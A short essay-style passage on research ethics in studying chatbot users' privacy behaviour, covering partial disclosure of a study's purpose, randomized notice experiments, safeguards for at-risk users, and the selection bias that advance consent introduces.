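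Researchers sometimes compromise by telling participants that they are in a study but withholding its exact purpose until the end. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* did this so that participants wouldn't become careful just because they heard the word "privacy". The participants still knew that researchers were watching them, so the method removed only part of the observer effect. Withholding the purpose is easier to justify when the risk is low and people can withdraw their data once they learn it.

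A randomized notice experiment raises a similar problem, because telling every participant about it would ruin the comparison. The company could limit the experiment to adding notices, so that nobody received less information than before. Even then, a prominent warning might stop a suicidal user from asking for help. The company would need to exclude minors, make clear that help is available, and end the experiment early if people in danger seemed to stop speaking up.

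The company could also ask users in advance to agree to experiments whose details it would explain afterwards. The people who agreed would probably be more trusting than average, so the experiment might underestimate how much a notice affects everyone else. But the company could report how many people refused, whereas it could not count those who quietly changed what they typed after learning of a secret study.
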